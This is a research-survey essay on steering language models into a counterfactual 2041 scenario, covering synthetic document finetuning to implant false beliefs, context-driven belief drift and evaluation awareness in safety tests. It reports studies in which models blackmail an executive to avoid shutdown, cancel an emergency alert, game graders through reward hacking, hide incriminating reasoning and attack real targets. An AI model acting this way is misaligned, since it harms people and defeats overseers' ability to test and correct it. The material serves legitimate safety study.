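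The exponent makes the starting odds very important. If α were 0.5, halving the size of b would cut the number of examples needed to a quarter, for example from 100 to 25. This supports choosing a less surprising final condition, but it doesn't show that an intermediate condition helps reach a surprising one, because the formula contains only the starting odds and the total evidence. The experiments used yes-or-no questions and a repeated pattern, and the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nobody knows whether a history made of different events would produce the same curve.

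In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked larger chat models a question, gave them a long task and then asked the question again. In one task, two models debated moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. After ten rounds, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When the other model used information to persuade it, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases.

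In a different task, nobody tried to persuade the models, which makes it more like a prompt made of documents. The models answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control, before and after reading up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures. Grok 4 changed its answer 27.2% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 18.4% and GPT-5 13.5%. When the models searched for material on the topics themselves, they changed their answers less often, at 10.8%, 10.6% and 1.7% respectively.

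More text didn't always mean more change. Geng and colleagues compared readings of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. The shift generally grew with length for two conservative books, but most of any shift came early for two progressive ones. In the persuasion task, the model's stated positions also changed in the first few rounds, while its behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. The researchers measured behaviour by giving the model a job and recording which tools it chose, where each tool implied a position.

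The two measures often gave different results. After the debates, GPT-5 changed its behaviour less often than its stated position (40.6% against 54.7%), while Claude 4 Sonnet changed its behaviour more often than its stated position (40.0% against 24.9%). So a prompted model may say the treaty exists but write an article that ignores it, or write as if the treaty exists while saying it doesn't.

These results are better evidence of drift than of acceptance. The questions were about opinions, and the researchers chose safety requests on which models already disagreed, so many of the positions were probably easy to change. A model that becomes more conservative after reading a conservative book hasn't necessarily accepted any particular fact from it. The study does show that ordinary reading can change what a model later writes, even without instructions. But the same tendency could work against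 the author if the model's continuation starts to resemble ordinary AI news from 2026.

The evidence for compounding error is clearer. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of writing and problem-solving tasks, giving the instructions either in full at the start or gradually over a conversation. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came gradually. The models' best-case performance fell somewhat, but most of the drop came from lower reliability. Once a model made a mistake, it usually didn't recover.

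Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the cause of the drop. They argue that the models are capable enough but misinterpret what the user wants, and their method for correcting this reduced the drop significantly across a range of models. Under either explanation, revealing the history one step at a time is risky. A model given only the insurers' decision has to predict where events are heading, and it may write two years of history based on a wrong prediction before the treaty appears.

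Small error rates compound over many steps. If each generated step has a 5% chance of introducing a contradiction, ten steps have only about a 60% chance of containing none. The author can reduce this risk by rejecting faulty candidates before the model builds on them. Once the history is complete, it also helps to put only the chosen steps into a new prompt and generate the review from there. This removes any leftover instructions and rejected guesses from the context, and gives the model the whole history before it starts writing.

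None of these studies compares a gradual approach with an abrupt one that ends in the same state. An author can test this on a small scale with three prompts for the 2041 review. The first puts all four news items before the review, the second puts only the treaty report there, and the third puts three items of similar length about fishing quotas before the treaty report. If the article is equally consistent with the treaty in all three cases, the earlier steps aren't needed, and omitting them removes three chances of a mistake.

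## Training the condition into the model with synthetic documents

A prompt can add evidence for the intended world, but it can't change the prior odds, which come from the model's training and may be low for a halt in 2029. Further training can change those odds. Synthetic document finetuning continues the training on thousands of invented documents that treat the condition as true, so that the model assigns the halt a high probability even before it is given a prompt.

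In the earlier calculation, the format and metadata left the 2041 article with weights of 1 for genuine, 2 for fiction and 20 for imitation. Suppose the extra training multiplies the genuine weight by 100, again an invented number, and leaves the others unchanged. The probability that the page is genuine then rises from 4.3% to about 82%. As with a milder condition, the gain would be smaller if the model also came to expect more fiction and hoaxes about the treaty.

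### From a description to a trained model

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard procedure. The procedure starts with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. For the running example, this would cover the 2029 treaty, the size of training run it still allows, and the eleven older models that researchers study.

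A language model then condenses the description into key facts and lists types of document that might mention each one, such as trade press articles, textbook chapters and university computing policies. It comes up with specific ideas for each type, writes several documents for each idea, and revises them to remove contradictions and unfilled placeholders.

The developers train the target model to predict these documents token by token, as if they were more of its original training data. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for a single claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with a cheaper model.

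The last step is to test whether the model treats the claim as true. An easy test is a multiple-choice question. A harder one is to give the model full descriptions of the true and false versions and ask which is more likely.

The 2041 review needs an extra precaution, because the model will learn everything in the documents, including any invented research. If the documents report made-up results on how language models store facts, the review will probably repeat them. The documents should describe the halt and its effects on laboratories, but not any research findings.

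### Which claims take hold

Wang and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and other models on three kinds of claims. Some described false events dated after the model's training data ended, such as a $5 billion AI project called Gateway in place of the real $500 billion Stargate. Some contradicted events in the training data, such as the claim that twelve nations bid for the 2034 World Cup, when Saudi Arabia was the only bidder. The rest were "egregiously false", such as the claims that cakes need frozen butter and a 450°F oven, or that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

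The models absorbed all but the most implausible claims, though some only partly. After training on the inverse cube law, Haiku used it to solve a physics problem, but picked the correct law when asked to choose between the two.

Slocum and colleagues added a fourth kind, technical falsehoods that sound plausible, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. They implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared finetuning with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts per claim and the researchers kept the most effective one. AlphaEdit changes individual associations inside the network, such as the link between cakes and 350°F.

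They first tested generality, or whether the model uses a claim that the prompt doesn't mention. They asked a model with the false baking temperature to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompting and finetuning both did well, except on egregious claims in agentic tasks. AlphaEdit did poorly, partly because it works on short statements. A statement like "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but a sentence long enough to identify it blurs the association that the method has to change.

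When challenged, prompted models often stopped affirming the claim, while finetuned models mostly continued to affirm it unless it was egregious. The researchers warned the model that its recent training contained something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Longer reasoning made almost no difference to a finetuned Qwen model, at least up to about 1,200 tokens.

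This advantage matters less to someone who wants the 2041 review. Nobody will argue with the model while it writes, so using the treaty consistently is more important than defending it, and prompting did well at consistent use. Wang and colleagues found that a system prompt worked at least as well as finetuning for fairly plausible claims. Finetuning helped most with implausible claims, which were also the ones that stayed fragile.

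Slocum and colleagues then looked for traces of disbelief in the model's internal activity. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained a classifier to find any single pattern that separated the false claims from the true ones, always testing it on a subject it had not seen. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the false events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before then. But detection doesn't prove disbelief, since the classifier may have picked up some quirk of the documents, which used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do.

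Before any finetuning, the researchers measured how plausible the model found each claim by the probability it gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. This probability explained roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Asking the model to rate a claim's plausibility was much less informative. An author could therefore use multiple-choice probabilities to compare several causes of a halt before paying for any documents.

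A treaty in 2029 resembles the claims that were easiest to train in, because no training text records that it didn't happen. Jermyn's ban on machine learning research in 2000 would be much harder, since the training data contains decades of that research. But the late events in these experiments were mostly small, and the researchers had chosen true events so surprising that the false versions often seemed more likely. A treaty with twelve years of consequences is a larger claim, and Slocum and colleagues caution that they studied isolated facts rather than connected sets of beliefs.

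### What the documents need

Training documents apparently don't have to look real to be effective, although prompts do. Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents, full of contradictions, vague statements and placeholders, and had Claude revise them with one aim at a time. Making the documents consistent with the universe context or stating the claim more directly helped substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them all, made no difference.

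A correction by Wang and colleagues also suggests that consistency matters. They had reported that revising the documents greatly strengthened the implanted claims. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had not been given the universe context, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

Even a warning at the top of every document had little effect. Slocum and colleagues added a notice saying that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. One version also listed the false parts. The notices weakened the model's belief in only the egregious claims, although it could easily recognise the documents as false when asked about them.

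Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in newer models, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1, and called it negation neglect. Models also learned claims labelled as fiction as if they were true. They could learn a claim together with its label, but this was unstable under further training. In the discussion of *Negation neglect*, a reader asked whether the same thing happens outside experiments. Would a model report as fact that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic medal if its training data contained enough copies of a novel in which he wins one, and nobody had written that he hadn't?

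A model is therefore less likely to treat a claim as fiction when it is trained on the claim than when it reads the claim in a prompt. But role play can still keep the model from accepting the claim. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats that instructed it to pretend a claim was true, it no longer accepted the claim once they removed the instruction. They suspect that the training changed how the model role-plays without changing its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective at preventing acceptance when it appeared in documents than in chats.

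Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of document variety by changing the number of distinct instructions used to generate the documents, while keeping the total at 40,000. Paraphrases of the universe context were enough for direct questions, but more varied documents made the model much better at applying the claim to indirectly related tasks. For example, a model could learn from paraphrases to confirm that the treaty exists, but it needs many kinds of document to work out which experiments the treaty prevented.

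The claims usually began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For plausible claims, developers can generate fewer documents and repeat them. For egregious claims, repetition is a poor substitute for unique documents. One egregious claim was that human reviewers always ignore code below a certain kind of comment. When the researchers replaced 40,000 unique documents with 2,000 repeated ones, the share of answers consistent with this claim fell from 80% to 50%.

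Højmark and Scheurer (2026) describe similar experience at the safety organisation Apollo Research in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. They got good results from about 9,600 longer documents, and three passes through the same text worked best in several experiments. They also found that a large collection can be less varied than it seems. The name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in their synthetic data before they added random names to the instructions and listed patterns to avoid.

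### Too little use and too much

Højmark and Scheurer found that models often answered questions about an implanted claim correctly but ignored it in other tasks. Making the documents more specific to the task helped. If the task was to rewrite a program in TypeScript, a document about European regulators preferring cautious programming might not have an effect, but one about their rules for TypeScript would have one. For the 2041 review, the collection should include research written under the treaty as well as news about diplomats, even though the research is harder to write without inventing findings.

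The opposite problem is that the model brings the claim up where it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results. When they asked the model what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, it mentioned Relyvrio.

Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this effect. So did putting a marker before each synthetic document and excluding the marker from the training loss, as earlier experiments did with metadata. The model then learned to raise the subject mainly after the marker. Højmark and Scheurer dropped both measures when they wanted the claim to influence more tasks. An author could keep the marker during training and try the final prompt with and without it, to see which version gives the treaty the right prominence.

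Training separately for every claim is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would accept any claim. They put each synthetic document after a tag containing its claim, and trained the model on documents about thousands of claims. A user could then put a new claim in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that treated a new claim as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

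This would let an author try many versions of the treaty with little extra work. But the claims held up less well when challenged than individually trained ones, and the method worked poorly for events after the end of the training data. The model had no earlier information about those events, so it tended to cite the tag as its source. The 2029 treaty is such an event. The experiments also used only models with at most 27 billion parameters.

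### Passing the tests without changing later behaviour

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* reports a partial replication of Wang and colleagues' results. It argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs, and that the main problem is measuring the tendencies that matter. A claim may also be useful without passing the strictest test. Wang and colleagues taught a model the claim that reviewers ignore code below certain comments, and instructed it to hide security flaws in code. The model sometimes added such comments, although it recognised the claim as false when asked to compare it with the truth.

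Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a failure in the other direction. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in a test instead of solving the task. Models that learn to do this can start misbehaving more widely, for example by blackmailing people to avoid monitoring. Training with a prompt that presents reward hacking as acceptable largely prevents the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny asked whether synthetic documents with the same message would also prevent it.

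Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then expressed this view when asked directly, applied it in related tasks and defended it when challenged. The researchers next trained it on coding problems with faulty tests, where it learned to cheat. It became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without training on the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

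Documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical views did work as planned, and models that learned to cheat went on to express those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add a new association but don't easily override an old one. Their main experiment was about a value judgement and its effect on later training, so it may have little bearing on a treaty and a single article.

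If the distinction does apply, though, finetuning may work poorly for the 2041 review. The treaty is a new fact, but its main consequence is that AI stops improving, which contradicts a strong pattern in the training data. Like a prompted model, a finetuned one might confirm that the treaty exists but write as if it didn't. The published tests mostly measure a chat model's answers and actions, so the author should also check how the model continues documents.

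### Side effects and reversal

Training on a false claim can affect other things the model has learned. *What happens when you train models on false facts* compares models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The smaller one changed related beliefs in the expected direction, but also changed unrelated ones. The larger one changed fewer unrelated beliefs, but didn't always update related ones. A model could therefore learn of the treaty without learning that the market for the largest chips collapsed, or could lose an unrelated fact the review needs.

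Sutradhar and Roger also measured how well models distinguished real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, and from invented names they had never seen. Models finetuned on a single claim lost much of this ability, while the model trained with tags kept most of it. Losing this ability is a serious drawback for a research review, whose author needs to distinguish real studies from invented ones.

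The effect on general ability varies. Wang and colleagues found little change in Haiku and Llama but large drops in GPT-4o-mini, which they attributed to the restricted form of finetuning available for it. Højmark and Scheurer found that between 2% and 10% of answers from gpt-oss-120b trailed off into random text or something like a web page, while answers from Kimi K2.5 almost never did. They had trained the models on plain documents after chat training, which may have weakened the tendency to end an answer.

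An implanted claim is hard to remove by ordinary use. Finetuning on mathematics didn't weaken the claims that Wang and colleagues implanted. Giving the model the true description in its system prompt reversed its multiple-choice answers but had less effect on its open-ended ones. So someone who had finished the 2041 review could not rely on a prompt to restore the model's ordinary behavior.

The simple solution is to keep an unmodified copy of the model. Most of these experiments also used LoRA, a form of finetuning that stores the changes in a small, separate set of weights that developers can remove. Neither precaution helps if the synthetic documents reach the public web and other developers train on them.

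### The objection to deceiving models

Wang and colleagues raise an ethical objection to their own method. Language models often express discomfort at the idea of being taught falsehoods, and it is an open question whether such preferences deserve moral weight. A practical objection is that models that come to expect people to alter their beliefs may trust human statements less, including true ones. This could matter if a developer needed an AI system to believe a promise or a safety instruction.

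Critics consider finetuning a model on false documents worse than training it on web text that already contains falsehoods. Developers can't remove every lie from the web, but they choose finetuning data deliberately, and it is one of their most direct ways of instructing a model. Using it to implant falsehoods gives the model a reason to doubt everything else it learns through finetuning.

Wang and colleagues recommend caution outside research. If a developer releases such a model widely, they suggest that the developer tell the model about this training, without necessarily naming the false claims, and announce the decision publicly. Defenders of this approach compare it to a virology professor who announces on the first day that the course includes some false material to hinder anyone who wants to make a weapon. Students could still trust the professor on other subjects.

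Critics answer that the model would learn from such an announcement that its developers are willing to corrupt even its most trusted source of information. Limiting the practice to research models may not help much, because a released model often can't reliably distinguish real conversations from laboratory tests and may apply the same suspicion to both.

In a related exchange, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, one commenter doubted that models would object to synthetic documents in particular. Cost, quality and availability already determine what goes into training data, so a model has little reason to expect that data to meet some natural standard. Anthropic also trains Claude on synthetic documents that reflect the principles it wants Claude to follow. Future models may therefore expect invented documents in their training even if nobody uses such documents to implant falsehoods.

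Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' post about the technique before implanting false claims. The claims took hold just as well, so knowing about the technique didn't protect the model. The experiment didn't measure whether the model became less willing to believe true statements. The models were also much less capable than today's best, which may be better at noticing the deception.

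For the 2041 review, a developer could use a research copy of the model that is never released to the public and label every document as invented. The experiments with warnings suggest that the labels would hardly weaken a plausible claim, so the model would learn about the treaty almost as if they weren't there. But that would also make the labels a poor way to tell the model that the documents are invented.

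## Checking whether the model accepts the scenario

Someone producing the 2041 review can put the treaty into the prompt or train it into the model, but can't see directly how much weight the model gives to each explanation of the page. Most of the evidence is in what the model writes. An article that is consistent with the treaty may come from a model that treats the page as genuine, or from one that treats it as a careful imitation and continues the imitation.

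### Testing a draft

The simplest check is to generate many continuations and count those that depart from the scenario. It helps to decide beforehand what counts as a departure, such as a citation of a large model trained after 2029, a remark that the scenario is hypothetical, or the start of another prompt. Even if all of 20 continuations stay within the scenario, the true rate of departure could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 such continuations, the limit falls to about 3%. Each continuation should be as long as the article the user wants, since a model can drift from its premise after several pages.

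A good score can be misleading because the count detects stories and slips but misses careful imitation almost entirely. With the format and metadata in place, the earlier calculation gave the genuine reading a weight of 1, fiction 2 and deliberate imitation 20. Suppose 95% of continuations respect the treaty under the genuine and imitation readings, and 40% do under fiction. About 90 of every 100 continuations would then pass, but only about four of those would come from the genuine reading.

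The author can also test whether the model predicts facts that follow from the treaty but aren't stated in the article. A base model may not answer a direct question, so it is better to add an unfinished sentence to a copy of the article, such as "The largest model that any laboratory trained in 2035 had", and see what size the base model predicts. A wrong answer shows that it hasn't worked out what the treaty would prevent, but a right answer is weaker evidence that it accepts the scenario. Someone reading a novel about the treaty could work out the same facts without believing any of it.

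To test the source instead of the contents, the author can end the page with "The text above comes from" and compare the probabilities of "a journal" and "a short story". But this sentence hardly ever follows a real article, so adding it makes the page look more like a test. GPT-3.5's answers about dated newspaper articles were also erratic, which is another reason not to rely on the result.

The author can test the page without asking the model any questions by comparing it with a copy labelled as fiction. The author puts "A short story" above the title in one copy, leaves another unchanged, generates a hundred continuations of each, and asks someone to sort them without knowing which is which. If the two sets look alike, the model may already have been treating the unlabelled page as fiction, or it may have ignored the label. A third set, continued from a real review, helps to separate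 these cases. If all three sets are sober articles, the model probably ignored the label. If only the labelled page leads to scenes and characters, the model probably isn't treating the unlabelled one as an ordinary story, though it could still be treating it as a fictional research paper like *Game of Drones*.

Some chat models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the author can check it for doubts about the page. An explicit doubt is good evidence that the model has rejected the premise. Finding no doubts is only weak evidence that the model has accepted the premise, because the written reasoning may leave out things that affect the answer.

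### What chat models do in invented situations

Safety researchers have the same problem when they test chat models. They invent a situation, such as a company whose email the model manages, to learn what the model would do if it were real. The main alternative explanation for what the model sees is that it is being tested, and researchers call a model's recognition of this "evaluation awareness". Their tests provide by far the most evidence on how models respond to artificial scenarios.

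In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use substantially better than chance, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested.

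Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) compares how a model behaves when it says a scenario is real with how it behaves when it says the scenario is a test. The model plays Alex, an AI agent that oversees email at a fictional company. Alex reads that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and will shut Alex down that afternoon and replace it. Anthropic arranged the details so that blackmail seemed the only way to prevent the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction.

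In another version, Anthropic told the model to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before acting. Across 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 called the situation an evaluation 64.8% of the time and real 21.4% of the time, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs it called real, but in only 6.5% of those it called an evaluation.

Anthropic suggests that models may assume a situation is real unless someone raises the question, since only the runs called real came near the usual rate of blackmail. However, the 55.1% rate in those runs is still well below the 86% to 96% that Claude Opus 4 reached without the notice, so raising the question may have changed the model's behaviour even in runs it called real. The model sorted the runs itself, and whatever led it to call a run real may also have made blackmail more likely, in which case its verdict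 wasn't the whole cause of the difference. Anthropic adds that the stated reasoning may not show what the model actually concluded.

A model sometimes goes along with a scenario that it has called artificial. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson in about one in fifteen of the runs that it called an evaluation. Anthropic also built a scenario that it described as extremely contrived, in which the model could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die in a server room. Seven of the ten models in the results canceled the alert in more than half of their runs. They may have overlooked how contrived the scenario was or continued it as a thriller, and we can't tell which from the action alone.

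A model can also accept a scenario but doubt a statement within it. In one version, the emails said that the replacement system had exactly the same priorities as Alex. Some models objected that nobody could verify this. Similarly, a model might treat the 2041 review as a genuine article that is wrong about the treaty.

Later experiments examined whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. It cites work by Aranguri and Bloom in which statements about being tested made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse dangerous requests more often, and work by Schoen and colleagues in which such reasoning made models less likely to take covert actions. It also reports that models finetuned on synthetic documents about the design of evaluations scored as safer without mentioning a test, so reading their reasoning would not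 have revealed the effect.

Different checks often disagree. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring evaluation awareness in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that a model's behaviour varies with how it describes the suspected test. Counting all such models simply as "aware" would hide this variation. For example, a chat model that takes the 2041 page for a test of writing skill may produce an excellent imitation, while one that takes it for a test of honesty may object that no such treaty exists.

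### Making the scenarios more realistic

Anthropic's open-source tool Petri runs many of these tests automatically. One model, the auditor, simulates the situation around the model under test, and another scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of cue that can give a test away. Environmental cues include implausible users, inconsistent replies from software and obviously planted temptations. Cues from the task itself, such as unusual authority or contradictory goals, can't be removed without defeating the purpose of the test. In the 2041 review, a wrong volume number would be an environmental cue, while the treaty is part of the task.

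Anthropic tried to remove the environmental cues by rewriting each scenario's instructions with more specific background and by adding a classifier that made the auditor rewrite anything implausible. On Claude models, the new instructions alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7% relative to the original version, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These figures cover only cases where the model put its suspicion into words.

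The changes made temptations appear later and among more ordinary material, and some models missed them entirely. A prompt's author could cause the same problem by mentioning the treaty too discreetly. The continuation would then contain no doubts about the treaty, but only because the model had missed it.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism without relying on what the tested model says. They showed a judge model one transcript from a test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the test, and it would be 50% if the judge were guessing. On coding tasks designed to tempt a model to cheat, giving the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

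The same materials barely improved a scenario in which the model could prevent its own shutdown. With them, the scenario's win rate against a varied set of real conversations stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. As in the earlier calculation, a milder condition may help more than a more realistic format.

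Kissane and colleagues also examined which cues the judge cited in its reasoning when it correctly identified a test. It often called the transcript "too clean", and it also mentioned unrealistic users, artificial pressure and inconsistent tool results. The real materials made the first three complaints less common but complaints about inconsistency slightly more common, probably because a complicated environment is harder for the auditor to keep consistent. Adding metadata to the 2041 review can likewise make it more realistic but harder to keep consistent.

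Strange content can make even a genuine transcript look like a test. When Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of real conversations, it tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as the tests. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. An author who uses a judge model should therefore also show it some real but surprising documents. If the judge rejects those too, it may have rejected the 2041 page only because the page is unusual.

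Models also make the opposite mistake. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* discusses two incidents in which Claude agents attacked real targets on the internet during tests of their hacking ability. The agents sometimes seemed to believe that parts of the real world, including the people they were attacking, were simulated.

According to *Measuring eval awareness*, order also biases the realism win rate, because judges find a transcript more realistic when it comes second in the pair. Compared with the same judges' separate ratings of each transcript, the win rates overstated realism by 4 to 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 28 to 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main judge that Kissane and colleagues used. This casts more doubt on how realistic the improved tests were than on whether they improved. An author who compares the 2041 page with real reviews can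 show the judge each pair in both orders to correct for position.

*Improving audit realism with inference time compute* describes two methods that raise realism further. One repeatedly criticises and revises the auditor's messages, and the other places the tested model inside the software a real coding agent would use. Together, they tripled Petri's realism win rate and substantially reduced spontaneous remarks about being tested. However, models that make fewer such remarks may still recognise tests just as often. The researcher Igor Ivanov found that Petri's own measures worked well against the remarks, but that the results looked less favourable when he asked models directly whether a transcript came from a test, as Needham and colleagues had done.

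More realistic scenarios don't always change behaviour. In Kissane and colleagues' coding tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often with the real materials as without them. They caution that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in, and their tests may not have made the model nearly that certain.

### Tests built from real conversations

A more direct way to make a test realistic is to start from something that really happened. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying information removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply.

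They checked the results in three ways, all using GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model labelled each transcript as real use or a test. Another model read the written reasoning for statements about being in an alignment test. A third check looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

| Check | Real conversations | Simulated from real ones | Traditional tests |
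|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

When asked, GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every traditional test. But in its reasoning, it mentioned an alignment test in at most about a quarter of the transcripts from any group of tests, and never in tests of ability, such as mathematics problems. An author who relied on the written reasoning alone would have approved many prompts that the model could easily recognise as artificial.

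The model seems to have based most of its labels on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The mistake is understandable, because these people were giving the model an exercise.

Conversations in which the model uses software are harder to simulate, because the files and websites keep changing. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the software's responses. At first, a judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the imitating model received the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services.

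This method works because the difficult material is already real, so it can't supply a conversation or an article from 2041. The author can borrow the structure and some sentences from a real review, but still has to invent the treaty and everything that followed from it. OpenAI similarly notes in its summary of the work that past conversations may not match how people behave after a major event.

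### Findings from the 2026 system cards

AI companies publish a system card, a report on testing and safety, when they release a major model. Recent cards show that models still often recognize tests, despite this work on realism. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 looks at internal activity instead. An investigator with tools for interpreting that activity reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35%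 for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

This comes closer than written reasoning to showing what the model accepts, but it depends on the investigator and the judge interpreting the activity correctly. Cheema also objects that the card gives almost no indication of how, or how much, the model's choices changed. In the 2041 review, that would be like learning that the model suspects the page is invented, but not whether the article is worse for it.

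OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates these two questions more clearly by distinguishing metagaming in the model's written reasoning from "oversight gaming", where the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. The card reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but lists evaluation awareness as one limit on the evidence for this. Astra is also better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it, so reading that reasoning is a weaker check than it was. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples when Astra reasoned at high effort.

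In one test, OpenAI researchers gave Astra and Sol difficult hacking problems and hid a second "flag", the string that proves a successful attack, in the software running the test. Astra never tried to take this shortcut, while Sol usually did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the set-up was contrived and easy to recognise as a test, and that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs. Its restraint may therefore be weak evidence of what it would do outside a test.

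In Anthropic's Petri tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro mentioned being tested more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but much less often than recent Claude models. These percentages can't be used to rank models across companies, because the tests and the definitions of awareness differ.

### What carries over to a base model

All these results come from chat models, and later training may have produced part of what they measure. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed OpenAI's o3 through a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, before any safety training. The stage included no alignment tests, yet the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being in one rose from 2% to 20.6%.

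A model trained with rewards may learn to work out what the grader favors, which gives it a reason to look for signs of a test. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it has no comparable reason. The high rates in the system cards may therefore overstate how often a base model would treat the 2041 page as a test. The 2% figure doesn't settle this, because by then the model was writing out its reasoning and was no longer a base model.

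Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found several reasons to distrust written reasoning. The model sometimes used "training" and "evaluation" interchangeably, or switched between stated beliefs. It increasingly referred to oversight with odd words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", which a search for "test" would miss. In one scenario about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between the end of this stage and the model's release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In later Petri case studies, Anthropic mainly chose transcripts where the model didn't mention a test, but acknowledged that this is far from enough to rule out subtler recognition.

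A base model continuing the 2041 review doesn't write out its reasoning first, so there is none to check. But its misreadings may be easier to see. A chat model that treats the scenario as a likely test can still give a polished answer. A base model that treats the page as an exam question may continue with the next question or the marking scheme, and one that treats it as a researcher's prompt may write more of the prompt. Counting such continuations should catch many of these misreadings but would still miss a convincing imitation.

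The cues probably carry over better than the rates, because they are features of the text. Excessive tidiness, contrived pressure, contradictory details and an exam-like layout can help a predictor infer why somebody wrote a page. A base model can also learn what tests look like from published examples and articles about them. In the finetuning result, documents about evaluations changed a model's behaviour even though it made no remarks about tests, which suggests that training on documents about tests can be enough to have an effect.

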